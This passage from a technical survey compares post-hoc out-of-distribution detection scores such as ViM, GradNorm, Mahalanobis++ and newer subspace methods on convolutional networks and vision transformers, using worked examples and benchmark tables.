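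The theory of Park, Chai and colleagues explains why feature norms are larger on ID images in networks whose features are never negative. It gives no reason to expect the same in vision transformers, because their layer normalisation produces negative values.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that Euclidean feature lengths varied strongly both within and between classes on a SwinV2-B, a larger relative of Swin-T. Layer normalisation therefore does not make the final features equally long in every transformer. Its learned gains can reintroduce differences in length. Swin networks also average the normalised patch vectors, and the average is shorter when those vectors point in different directions.

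Müller and Hein argue that OOD images do not generally have shorter features, contrary to what Park and colleagues reported. But on Müller and Hein's SwinV2-B, many NINCO images did have short features, which would help GradNorm. OOD features may therefore be shorter than in-distribution features on some transformers and longer on others.

GradNorm also fails on some convolutional networks. Its performance declined on wider BiT models and was close to chance on OpenOOD's ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. It does not fail on every transformer, however. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* covers 40 pretrained ViTs fine-tuned on four small datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GradNorm was the best of 21 scores for 13% of the combinations of network and OOD set, and ViM was the best for 11%.

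A score can win on some combinations and be unreliable on others. In that study, GradNorm belonged to only one of the groups of statistically tied leaders. It belonged to four after a filter removed the parts of each feature vector that lie outside the main directions of the predicted class. The filter improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons. This is consistent with the idea that irrelevant parts of the features distort the norm on these networks, but the filter can also change the probabilities, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the feature norm, U.

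### ViM when the logits keep every feature direction

The original argument for ViM was that the last layer discards some directions of the feature vector. On ImageNet, ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 logits. Unless the columns of the weight matrix W happen to be linearly dependent, every change in h changes at least one logit. The logits then determine the feature vector exactly:

h − o = W⁺f

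When the final layer's weight matrix W has only a trivial null space, the residual is a function of the logits f, r = ‖RᵀW⁺f‖, and adds no information to them. NuSA, which measures the share of the feature vector outside the null space, equals 1 for every image on such a network, so it cannot detect out-of-distribution images.

ViM can still improve on the energy score because energy is only one way to summarise the logits. For example, a network might have two features and three classes, with logits f₁ = h₁, f₂ = h₂ and f₃ = h₁ + h₂, and training features that all lie on the line h₁ = h₂.

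| Image | Features | Logits | Energy | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | (3, 3) | 3, 3, 6 | 6.10 | 0 |
| OOD image | (5, 1) | 5, 1, 6 | 6.32 | 2.83 |

The energy score ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID. The residual correctly identifies the image as OOD, even though this residual equals |f₁ − f₂|/√2 and can be computed from the logits alone. ViM gives extra weight to logit patterns that are rare in training, while the energy score does not account for their rarity. With Wang and colleagues' choice of D = 512 for ViT-B/16, the residual covers the remaining 256 directions.

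ViM's change of origin also generally cancels only part of the last layer's bias here, because there are fewer features than classes. The part that remains is the same for every image.

The number of classes matters as much as the architecture. The same ViT with a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier has at least 758 directions that affect no logit, so the original argument applies to it. This might help explain why residual and reconstruction scores did well on the fine-tuned ViTs above.

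### ViM on ViT, Swin and DeiT

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on three transformers, using the same four OOD sets as for BiT. ViT-B/16 and Swin were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K before training on ImageNet-1K. DeiT, which is the same size as ViT-B/16, was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROC, then FPR95. From here on, unless stated otherwise, FPR95 is again the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

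| Score | ViT-B/16 | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.40 / 41.65 | 87.57 / 43.44 | 79.48 / 66.43 |
| Energy | 94.90 / 22.43 | 87.77 / 35.08 | 72.80 / 70.14 |
| Residual | 92.93 / 30.23 | 92.88 / 37.38 | 84.15 / 74.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.02 / 19.45 | 92.16 / 40.39 | 85.03 / 73.18 |
| ViM | 96.23 / 18.07 | 94.11 / 31.04 | 85.25 / 69.95 |

ViM has the highest AUROC on each network. Its lead over the energy score is 1.3 points on ViT-B/16, 6.3 on Swin and 12.5 on DeiT. The lead on DeiT is as large as on BiT, although BiT's last layer discards more than a thousand directions and DeiT's generally discards none. ViM can therefore have a large lead without recovering discarded directions.

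Wang and colleagues conclude that ViM is robust to changes of architecture, but the FPR95 on DeiT does not support this. On DeiT, ViM accepts 69.95% of OOD images, compared with 66.43% for MSP and 63.92% for ODIN. FPR95 depends on the few ID images with the lowest scores. If some ID images have unusually long residuals, the threshold must drop to accept them, and many OOD images then pass too. The published averages do not show whether this happened on DeiT.

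ViM also did worse with ViT-B/16 than with BiT on one dataset, Textures, where its AUROC was 95.34% compared with 98.92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transformer responds strongly to local patches, so a texture that resembles part of a known object can look in-distribution.

In OpenOOD's near-OOD results, ViM compares better with MSP on transformers than on the ResNet-50, where it scores almost four points below MSP. On ViT-B/16, it beats MSP by 3.5 points, almost entirely because of NINCO, where it scores 84.64% and MSP scores 78.11%. On Swin-T, it scores 1.5 points below MSP.

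OpenOOD uses the same ViT-B/16 architecture as Wang and colleagues, but evidently with different weights. On iNaturalist, the energy score's AUROC is 98.66% with Wang and colleagues' network and 79.30% with OpenOOD's, while ViM's drops only from 99.41% to 95.72%. We can therefore predict little about how well a score will work from the architecture alone.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) studied this dependence with 296 ViTs. The ViTs differed in their pretraining data, the changes made to training images, and settings such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. Of these, 222 learned from labelled images in ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, and the others started from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. All 296 were last trained on ImageNet-1K.

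The best results on NINCO came from combining ImageNet-21K pretraining with the Mahalanobis score, which gave the best networks an FPR95 below 30%. When Müller and Hein used the largest logit as the score, ViT-B/16 networks with the same pretraining had an FPR95 of about 45% to 60%. Small changes in fine-tuning could still make the Mahalanobis score fail on simple synthetic images. With a learning rate of 0.01, most of the ImageNet-21K networks accepted almost none of these images as in-distribution. At 0.03, every network accepted at least 30% of them, although classification accuracy often hardly changed.

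For the networks pretrained with CLIP, feature-based scores, including ViM, did no better than scores based on the logits. Their FPR95 was often above 90%. Newer results suggest that CLIP pretraining alone does not explain these poor results. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein tested three CLIP networks with an extra round of training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes. ViM's average FPR95 was 7 to 10 points lower than MSP's on all three. *A Systematic Analysis* also includes 40 networks with a new linear classifier on top of unchanged CLIP or DINOv2 features (DINOv2 learns from images without labels). ViM was the best single choice for near-OOD images across these networks.

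Some of the benefit of ImageNet-21K pretraining may come from exposure to the test classes. All of SSB-hard's classes come from ImageNet-21K, so pretraining on the whole collection includes labelled examples of them, even though they are OOD for the final classifier.

### Feature length and the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average μ:

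d = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how widely training features spread around their class averages, so a deviation in a direction with little spread counts more. The score uses one Σ for all classes, which assumes that every class has the same spread. It also assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution. If they do, the lengths of feature vectors with 1,024 features, as in SwinV2-B, should vary little within a class. Müller and Hein confirmed this with simulated features, but the lengths of real feature vectors varied much more.

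Suppose features of class A have a length of about 10 and typically deviate by 1 from their average, while features of class B have a length of about 20 and typically deviate by 2. The shared variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 1.58. An OOD image with a feature length of 10 that lies 3 units from the average of class A is 3 typical deviations away using class A's own variance, but only 1.9 using the shared variance.

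*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its Euclidean length before computing the averages and Σ, and does the same to the feature vectors of new images. In the example, both classes then have a typical deviation of about 0.1, and the OOD image is 0.3 from class A, which is again three deviations.

On SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors tended to get in-distribution scores under the original method, whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and worsened when they shortened them. Normalisation greatly weakened the link between length and score, and it cut the mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 between the spread of individual classes and the shared spread.

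Across 44 ImageNet networks tested on the five OpenOOD sets, normalising the features lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. It improved the score on all but three networks, two of which were ViTs whose feature lengths already varied about as much as the normal distribution predicts. On three networks tested with 17 sets of synthetic images, the original score failed 5, 10 and 14 tests, while the normalised score failed none.

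The table gives the average FPR95 for some of these networks with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. DeiT3-B is a later version of DeiT, and ConvNeXtV2-B is a later version of the convolutional ConvNeXt.

| Network | Pretraining | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (AugReg) | None | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| ViT-B/16 (AugReg) | ImageNet-21K | 46.5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
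| DeiT3-B | None | 59.7 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| DeiT3-B | ImageNet-21K | 55.9 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| SwinV2-B | None | 62.4 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 40.1 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 43.4 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | None | 58.8 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 37.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 36.5 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.0 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50 (contrastive) | None | 54.0 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |

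ViM beats MSP on 41 of the 44 networks, so its average results are much more consistent across networks than GradNorm's. The size of its advantage still varies widely. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowers ViM's FPR95 by 36.5 points on ViT-B/16 but by 3.6 on DeiT3-B. Even among four ViT-B/16 networks that all used ImageNet-21K, ViM's FPR95 ranges from 26.9% to 53.9%.

The averages also don't show ViM's weakness on classes similar to the training classes. On the SwinV2-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining, ViM accepts only 1.7% of iNaturalist images, compared with 21.1% for MSP. But it accepts 75.7% of SSB-hard images, against 63.8% for MSP, and is also slightly worse than MSP on NINCO.

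Unnormalised feature scores fail most clearly on the contrastive ResNet-50, where Mahalanobis has an FPR95 of 95.5%. The network's training loss compares normalised features, so it doesn't directly constrain their length. Normalising the features more than halves this error rate.

Applying the same correction to ViM, by dividing its residual by the length of the shifted feature vector, gives nearly the ratio Guan and colleagues use. Applying it to GradNorm, which depends on the length itself, would discard much of what U contributes where longer features do indicate ID images.

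### One architecture with 56 training recipes

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl and co-authors tested 21 detectors, including GradNorm and ViM, on 56 ImageNet networks that share the ResNet-50 architecture but differ in how they were trained. The eight OOD sets include near-OOD and far-OOD images, digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images.

Modern training recipes often improved classification but worsened detection. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. TorchVision 2 combines both with several other techniques. In the table, mean AUROC is averaged over all 21 detectors and all eight sets, and mean feature length is relative to that of TorchVision 2. The last column gives FPR95 on iNaturalist with the largest logit as the score. Krumpl and co-authors used OpenOOD's code,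 so FPR95 here is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the score detects 95% of OOD images.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean AUROC | Mean feature length | FPR95, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19 | 89.07 | 2.91 | 30.62 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 | 2.22 | 57.70 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 | 1.40 | 70.93 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 | 1.00 | 77.52 |

As accuracy rises from the first row to the last, mean AUROC falls by almost 15 points. Across all 56 networks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.04. The strong correlation that Vaze and colleagues found on small benchmarks does not hold across networks whose training recipes differ this much.

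The newer recipes also shorten the feature vectors and reduce their variance, which could affect both GradNorm's feature norm and ViM's residual. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.18%, almost the same as a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, so GradNorm's good far-OOD result on it may depend on that recipe as well as on the architecture.

Krumpl and co-authors also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explains. The choice of detector alone accounts for 7.08% and the choice of network for 9.69%. The particular pairing of detector and network accounts for another 21.05%, or about a third when near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector, are excluded. A detector's average rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it suits a given network.

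Four ViT-B/16 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K were more accurate than the ResNets but not better at detecting OOD images on average. Detectors based on distances between features still worked fairly well, but those that clip or remove activations did much worse than on the ResNets.

### Predicting which score suits a network

*A Systematic Analysis* tests whether measurements of a trained network can predict which scores will suit it, without using OOD images. One measurement is the mismatch between the average features of each class and the classifier's weight vectors. This mismatch was between 0.03 and 0.13 on small convolutional networks called VGG-13, and between 0.85 and 1.27 on the fine-tuned ViTs. Energy and scores based on class boundaries or class directions did well on VGG-13, while residual and reconstruction scores led on the ViTs.

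Across the ViTs, networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with a correlation of 0.70. But a predictor trained on VGG-13 networks did not transfer to the ViTs. It recommended about eight scores for each network, and on average the best of them was further from the best available score than the best of eight chosen at random. The predictor rarely recommended residual scores because they had seldom performed best on VGG-13.

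The same study also tested 47 ImageNet networks from several families. Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 scores for 34% of the combinations of network and OOD set, and the original Mahalanobis score was best for 6%. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for the ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt families, but for the 16 ResNet-50 networks, a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries did better.

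## Why feature scores miss some inputs

A score such as Residual or Mahalanobis measures how unusual an image's features are, but an image from a new class may not have unusual features. The fur seals mistaken for sea lions are one example of this general problem, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

Feature scores can fail in two ways. With indistinguishable features, the network gives OOD images nearly the same feature vectors as ID images, so no score computed from the features can separate them. With irrelevant features, some direction in feature space separates the two groups, but the score also includes many directions that don't, and variation in those directions hides the difference.

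To illustrate the first failure, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, since fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck and dogs also have fur. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

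The evidence for this overlap is a plot of the first two principal components, so the dogs may still differ from the cats in other directions. In that case, part of the low AUROC would come from irrelevant features. Telling the two failures apart requires a test on the whole feature vector.

### Dividing the error between the two failures

Li and colleagues designed such a test by training a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to distinguish ID features from the features of one OOD dataset. They measured its AUROC on held-out images and attributed any remaining error to indistinguishable features.

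They then applied PCA to the ID and OOD features together and computed the Mahalanobis score using only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best AUROC. The improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score counts as the error due to irrelevant features. The full split is

1 − A_Maha = (1 − A_oracle) + (A_selected − A_Maha) + (A_oracle − A_selected)

where each A is an AUROC and the last term covers everything else. Suppose the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of 75%, selecting components raises it to 87%, and the oracle reaches 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 8 are then due to indistinguishable features, 12 to irrelevant features and 5 to other causes.

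The test used two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K, with three OOD sets: iNaturalist, Textures and ImageNet-OOD (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024). ImageNet-OOD contains images from ImageNet-21K classes that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, so it tests for new classes with little change in image style.

Li and colleagues chart the split without giving exact values. On iNaturalist and Textures, irrelevant features cause much of the error. On ImageNet-OOD, indistinguishable features matter too, since even the oracle cannot clearly separate the two groups. Selecting components raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average in the main comparison. For the two ViTs, selection closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

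A detector with only ID data cannot make this selection, and a selection made for one OOD dataset does not transfer to others. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it clearly worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Larger networks only slowly reduce the error from out-of-distribution inputs whose features are indistinguishable from in-distribution ones. DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network Li and colleagues tested, still had more than five points of this error on ImageNet-OOD.

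### How far to trust the oracle

The oracle trains on the same OOD dataset that it is tested on, so it can succeed by learning to recognise that dataset. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear classifier of this kind to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and got an average AUROC of 98.91%. When they fitted it on OOD datasets other than the test one, the AUROC fell to 91.65%. For CIFAR-100 networks, it fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the 80.84% of a score that uses no OOD data.

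Much of what the oracle learns is therefore specific to one collection of images, so the gap between an ordinary score and the oracle overstates how much a better detector could gain on unknown kinds of input. Restricting the oracle to linear boundaries seems to matter less, because a small neural network on the same ImageNet features reached 99.08%, hardly more than the linear classifier.

The size of the irrelevant part also depends on which score is examined. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, uses a similar split. It attributes a failure to the detectors if a linear classifier beats their average AUROC by at least five points. Two tasks met this condition, but neither met it when the classifier was compared with the best of the 15 detectors instead of their average.

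Li and colleagues' split likewise starts from the plain Mahalanobis score, and Müller and Hein found that normalising the features improved this score on most of their networks. However, Li and colleagues also compared the oracle with the best of six scores, including ViM, on twelve networks and still found a large gap.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two features, h₁ and h₂, and two classes, with logits h₁ and −h₁. In the training images, h₁ is 5 for one class and −5 for the other, and h₂ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 in both. The principal subspace is the h₁ axis, so the residual is the size of h₂. The average largest logit is 5 and the average residual is 0.2, so ViM multiplies the residual by their ratio, 25. The last column ranks images in the same order as ViM, with higher values for images more likely to be OOD.

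| Image | Features | Energy | Virtual logit | Virtual logit − energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | (5, 0.1) | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| ID image | (5, 0.2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| ID image | (5, 0.3) | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| OOD, moved outside the subspace | (5, 2) | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| OOD, moved inside the subspace | (4, 0.2) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| OOD, same features as an ID image | (5, 0.2) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

ViM easily detects the image that moved outside the subspace. The image that moved inside it has no extra residual, so only its energy score, which is one point lower than that of any ID image, can reveal it to ViM. A threshold on the energy score alone would detect this image. But even small differences in h₂ change the virtual logit of ID images by five points, and ViM scores the third ID image as more likely to be OOD. This is the irrelevant-features failure, with h₂ as the irrelevant direction.

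If the image had moved the other way, to (6, 0.2), both ViM and the energy score would rate it as more familiar than the average ID image. A score based on the distance from the class average along h₁ would detect it but miss the image at (5, 2). The last image in the table has features indistinguishable from those of ID images, so no score based on them can detect it.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a related limit for a version of the Mahalanobis score that treats all ID data as one group. If OOD features have the same spread as ID features but a different average, the score's AUROC depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread in the direction of the shift. Two shifts of the same relative size are equally easy for the score to detect, even if only one is typical of new classes.

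### ViM and the limits of combining features with logits

Li and colleagues found that ViM improved on the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet-OOD with ResNets, but hardly or not at all with ViTs. The Mahalanobis score with selected components beat ViM on all four networks. ViM did well on Textures with many networks, as it had in the paper that introduced it. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it did not consistently beat either MSP or the Mahalanobis score.

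A simpler combination, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis score and MSP, gave much the same pattern. It helped on Textures with some networks but had no clear advantage on the other two sets.

Logit-based and feature-based scores can fail on different images. On the "striped" class of the Textures dataset, logit-based scores performed close to chance, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 often made very confident predictions. A score that also uses the residual may still detect such images.

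Combining logits with a feature score can't help when the features are indistinguishable, because the logits are computed from the features. Two images with the same feature vector h have the same logits, residual and ViM score. This also happens in practice. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks with almost the same confidence as real trucks.

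Combining scores doesn't remove irrelevant features either. ViM computes its subspace and its constant α from training images, which contain no information about the directions in which new classes will differ.

ViM may leave out the directions that matter most on ImageNet-OOD. The selected Mahalanobis score keeps at most 256 high-variance components, while ViM's residual on a ResNet-50 uses only the components after the first 1,000. The comparison is rough because the two methods compute their components from different data.

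An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which gives low-variance directions less weight in the Mahalanobis score. Detection on ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they did so.

### Splitting features by their effect on the logits

Several later methods change the subspace to address these failures. Zöngür and colleagues split the feature vector according to the classifier's weights instead of the variance of the training features. Singular value decomposition (SVD) of the weight matrix W gives perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly a step in each direction changes the logits. The first group of directions gives what they call the decisive part of the feature vector, and the rest give the insignificant part. They place the boundary so that the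 two parts have the same average length on training images.

Their detector, ActSub, scores the two parts separately. The score for the insignificant part measures how closely its direction matches those of the most similar training images. The score for the decisive part is an energy score, computed after an existing method, SCALE, rescales the features. The final score is the product of the two, with an exponent that sets the weight of the first.

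The table compares three ways to split a ResNet-50's features. In the PCA split, the decisive part contains the 512 directions with the highest variance, and in the null-space split, the insignificant part contains only directions that change no logit. Each entry gives near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC on the OpenOOD sets.

| Split | Insignificant part alone | Decisive part alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
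| PCA | 64.10 / 71.55 | 80.97 / 96.10 | 80.40 / 96.17 |
| Null space | 66.43 / 92.20 | 81.68 / 96.35 | 80.04 / 96.78 |
| SVD | 67.51 / 92.74 | 84.90 / 93.58 | 84.24 / 96.96 |

On near-OOD images, the insignificant part scores below MSP's 76.02% under every split. Images from similar classes seem to differ from known ones mainly in directions that the classifier uses, which would explain why the residual adds little there. The SVD split gives the best near-OOD result because its decisive part leaves out weak directions as well as the null space. That part alone loses almost three points on far-OOD images, but adding the insignificant part recovers them.

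ActSub's AUROC is 12.2 points above ViM's on near-OOD images and 4.3 points above on far-OOD images. Most of this lead comes from SCALE, which is 9.3 and 3.9 points ahead of ViM without any split. The split adds the remaining 2.9 points on near-OOD images and 0.4 on far-OOD images.

ActSub's advantage nearly disappears on ViT-B/16, where SCALE works poorly. ActSub reaches 77.12% on near-OOD images and 90.64% on far-OOD images, compared with 77.03% and 92.84% for ViM. Replacing SCALE with GEN raises ActSub's results to 78.45% and 91.62%, but its far-OOD result is still below ViM's.

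### Reconstruction without training images

Wang, Lu and colleagues also apply SVD to the classifier's weights. Their method, ClaFR, computes the same kind of ratio as NuSA and needs no training images. It keeps the strongest directions until their singular values add up to 90% of the total:

S(x) = ‖Uᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The columns of U are the directions the method keeps, and a low score indicates an OOD image. The method suits cases where the training images are private. It stores about 12 MiB and takes 0.012 milliseconds per image, compared with about 20 GiB and 8.26 milliseconds for KNN.

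On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, ClaFR had a higher AUROC than ViM on all five OOD sets. The gain was 10.8 points on iNaturalist but only 1.8 on ImageNet-O, where ClaFR's FPR95 was slightly worse. Dividing by the length of the feature vector, as Guan and colleagues did, probably explains part of the gain on iNaturalist.

The results on MobileNet were more uneven. ClaFR led ViM by 20.7 points on SUN but fell 3.0 points behind on Textures and 9.5 points behind on ImageNet-O. Textures and ImageNet-O are among the sets where the training-based residual helps ViM most. ClaFR has no information about which of the classifier's directions the training images use, so it may accept an image that lies far from all the training images.

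ClaFR also remains weak when the OOD classes are similar to the training classes. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC is 75.29%, compared with 73.08% for ViM and 74.83% for MSP. In the two-dimensional example, ClaFR keeps only the h₁ direction. It gives the OOD image at (4, 0.2) a score of 0.9988, slightly higher than the 0.9982 it gives the ID image at (5, 0.3), so it misses the same OOD image as ViM.

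### Measuring distances in two subspaces

Late in training, the features of each class tend to gather around their average, so most of the features' energy ends up in a few directions, which span the principal subspace. In a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this subspace had 490 times as much energy as the rest of the feature space. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that these main directions, which carry the differences between classes, hide small anomalies in the other directions.

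Any score that measures distance in the full feature space can miss an OOD image that differs from ID images mainly outside the principal subspace. Suppose the distance from an ID image to its nearest neighbours is usually 1 unit within the principal subspace and 0.05 units outside it. An OOD image with the same distance within the subspace but 0.3 units outside it has a total distance of √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044, compared with 1.001 for a typical ID image. The distance outside the subspace is six times the usual value, but the total is only 4% larger.

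D-KNN scales each feature vector to length 1 and splits it into a principal and a residual part. It adds the average training feature back to each part, rescales both to length 1, and finds each one's distance to the k-th nearest training image. It then subtracts the in-distribution average from each distance, divides by the in-distribution standard deviation, and weights the two results equally. An unusual residual can then stand out even if residuals are tiny compared with the principal part.

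The clearest success is on MNIST digits with the CIFAR-100 network, where FPR95 falls from 31.3% with ordinary KNN to 2.3%. But the energy score accepts almost none of these digits (0.01%), so only some kinds of score have this problem.

D-KNN's gain over ViM is harder to judge. Across seven OOD sets, D-KNN's average AUROC is 93.7% for networks trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.6% for ViM. With CIFAR-10, the averages are 96.6% and 96.5%. ViM's CIFAR-100 results are unusually low. On Textures with a ResNet-18, Peng and colleagues report an AUROC of 62.2% for ViM, while OpenOOD measured 85.91% with the same architecture and training set. The networks were trained separately, but the difference is large enough to make the 26-point lead doubtful.

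On ImageNet, the average gain is only 1.1 points. The table shows how much each method's AUROC exceeds ViM's on a ResNet-50, using the ViM result from the same paper. ActSub's figures for SUN and Places come from a separate test with its own settings.

| OOD set | ActSub | ClaFR | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | +9.0 | +10.8 | +3.7 |
| SUN | +15.3 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| Places | +16.0 | +6.5 | −1.2 |
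| Textures | +0.3 | +3.0 | −1.2 |
| OpenImage-O | +3.6 | – | −4.6 |
| ImageNet-O | – | +1.8 | +8.8 |
| NINCO | +8.7 | – | +1.3 |
| SSB-hard | +15.6 | – | – |

The papers use different weights and settings, so the columns can't be used to rank the three methods. None of them gains much on Textures, where ViM leaves little room for improvement. D-KNN's largest gain is on ImageNet-O, but ordinary KNN scores higher both there (84.0% against 79.1%) and on Textures (97.2% against 95.6%). If hidden residuals were the main problem on these two sets, separating them out should have helped.

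*CORE* (2026) also splits the features into two perpendicular parts and scores them separately, one for the classifier's confidence and the other for whether the image belongs to the training distribution. Unlike the plain Residual score, it uses the direction of the second part. It ranked first in three of five combinations of network and dataset.

All these methods set their directions without using the OOD test inputs, although ActSub tunes its weighting on OOD validation images. They can reduce the harm from irrelevant features when those directions suit the test set, but they can't recover a difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs that is absent from the features.

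### Wrong question or useful filter

Li and colleagues conclude that using supervised classifiers to detect new classes is fundamentally flawed, and that no small change to the scores will fix it. Their experiments support the claim that these scores are not guaranteed to detect new classes. A network can be accurate on its own classes and still map a new class onto one of them, and the ID data contain no sign of this. Similarly, Franc and colleagues prove that no method trained only on ID data works for every kind of OOD input.

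The scores can still be useful despite these experiments, because a score that measures the wrong quantity is informative if that quantity usually differs between ID and OOD images. How often it does depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Balachandran found that a classifier trained with OOD examples beat the best ID-only detector by only 0.1 points of AUROC. On most near-OOD tests with text and documents, the gap was between 2 and 10 points, and in the hardest case it was 29.

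There is also a theoretical reason to expect some signal. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which OOD images share local features with a known class but lack its global ones. In this model, the logits of the classes the network does not predict are, on average, ranked in the reverse of their order for ID images. Noise can hide this pattern under ordinary training, so the result supports post-hoc detection in principle but does not guarantee that it will work well.

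The alternatives have similar weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. Training a CIFAR-10 network to make uncertain predictions on a collection of outlier images improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on unusual images of known classes by more than ten points.

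Post-hoc scores avoid that problem because they leave the classifier unchanged. Anyone who already has a trained classifier can judge a score by how many OOD images it catches for each ID image it rejects.

In Peng and colleagues' results for an ImageNet ResNet-50, a ViM threshold that rejects 5% of ID images also rejects 85% of Textures images, 51% of NINCO images and 27% of iNaturalist images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are OOD. The filter would reject 495 ID images, along with 85 of the OOD images if they are textures or 27 if they are unfamiliar plants.

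Such a filter can be worthwhile if a person checks the rejected images, or if rejecting a familiar image does little harm. But acceptance is weak evidence that an image belongs to a known class, since 73 of the 100 plants would pass.

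## Rejecting mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together

A filter of this kind targets only OOD images, so the images it accepts still include the classifier's mistakes on known classes. SIRC is meant to reject both with a single score. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Yang Li and co-authors, March 2026) uses two scores. An image is accepted only if it passes one threshold on an OOD score, such as ViM, and another on a confidence score, which is MSP in the paper's main experiments.

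In the earlier example, SIRC ranked an OOD image that the network classified with extreme confidence (MSP 0.999, feature score 4) above an ordinary ID image (MSP 0.95, feature score 10). Requiring both an MSP of at least 0.9 and a feature score of at least 7 accepts the ID image and rejects the OOD image, whose feature score is too low regardless of its MSP.

The drawback is that a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on the other. The same thresholds accept an image with values of 0.91 and 7.1, which barely passes both, and reject one with 0.999 and 6.9. Narasimhan and colleagues and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) both derive the optimal rule, which adds the two quantities so that a very good value on one can offset a poor value on the other. Using two thresholds is therefore not optimal in general, but it avoids putting the scores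 on a common scale.

### From AURC to DS-AURC

Yang Li and co-authors mix ID and OOD test images. They define risk as the share of accepted images that are either mistakes or OOD, and coverage as the share of ID images accepted. They multiply the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by 1,000, so an AURC of 200 means that errors make up 20% of accepted images, averaged over coverage levels. Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because full coverage requires accepting the classifier's mistakes. The minimum for a classifier with accuracy a is 1 − a + a ln a before scaling. At 81.79% accuracy, the scaled minimum is 17.7.

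Different pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage. Suppose one pair accepts 50 ID images, 5 of them misclassified, and 15 OOD images. Its risk is 20/65, or 31%. A pair with a stricter OOD threshold and a looser MSP threshold also accepts 50 ID images, 7 of them misclassified, but only 6 OOD images, so its risk is 13/56, or 23%. DS-AURC (DS stands for double scoring) takes the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each coverage and averages these risks.

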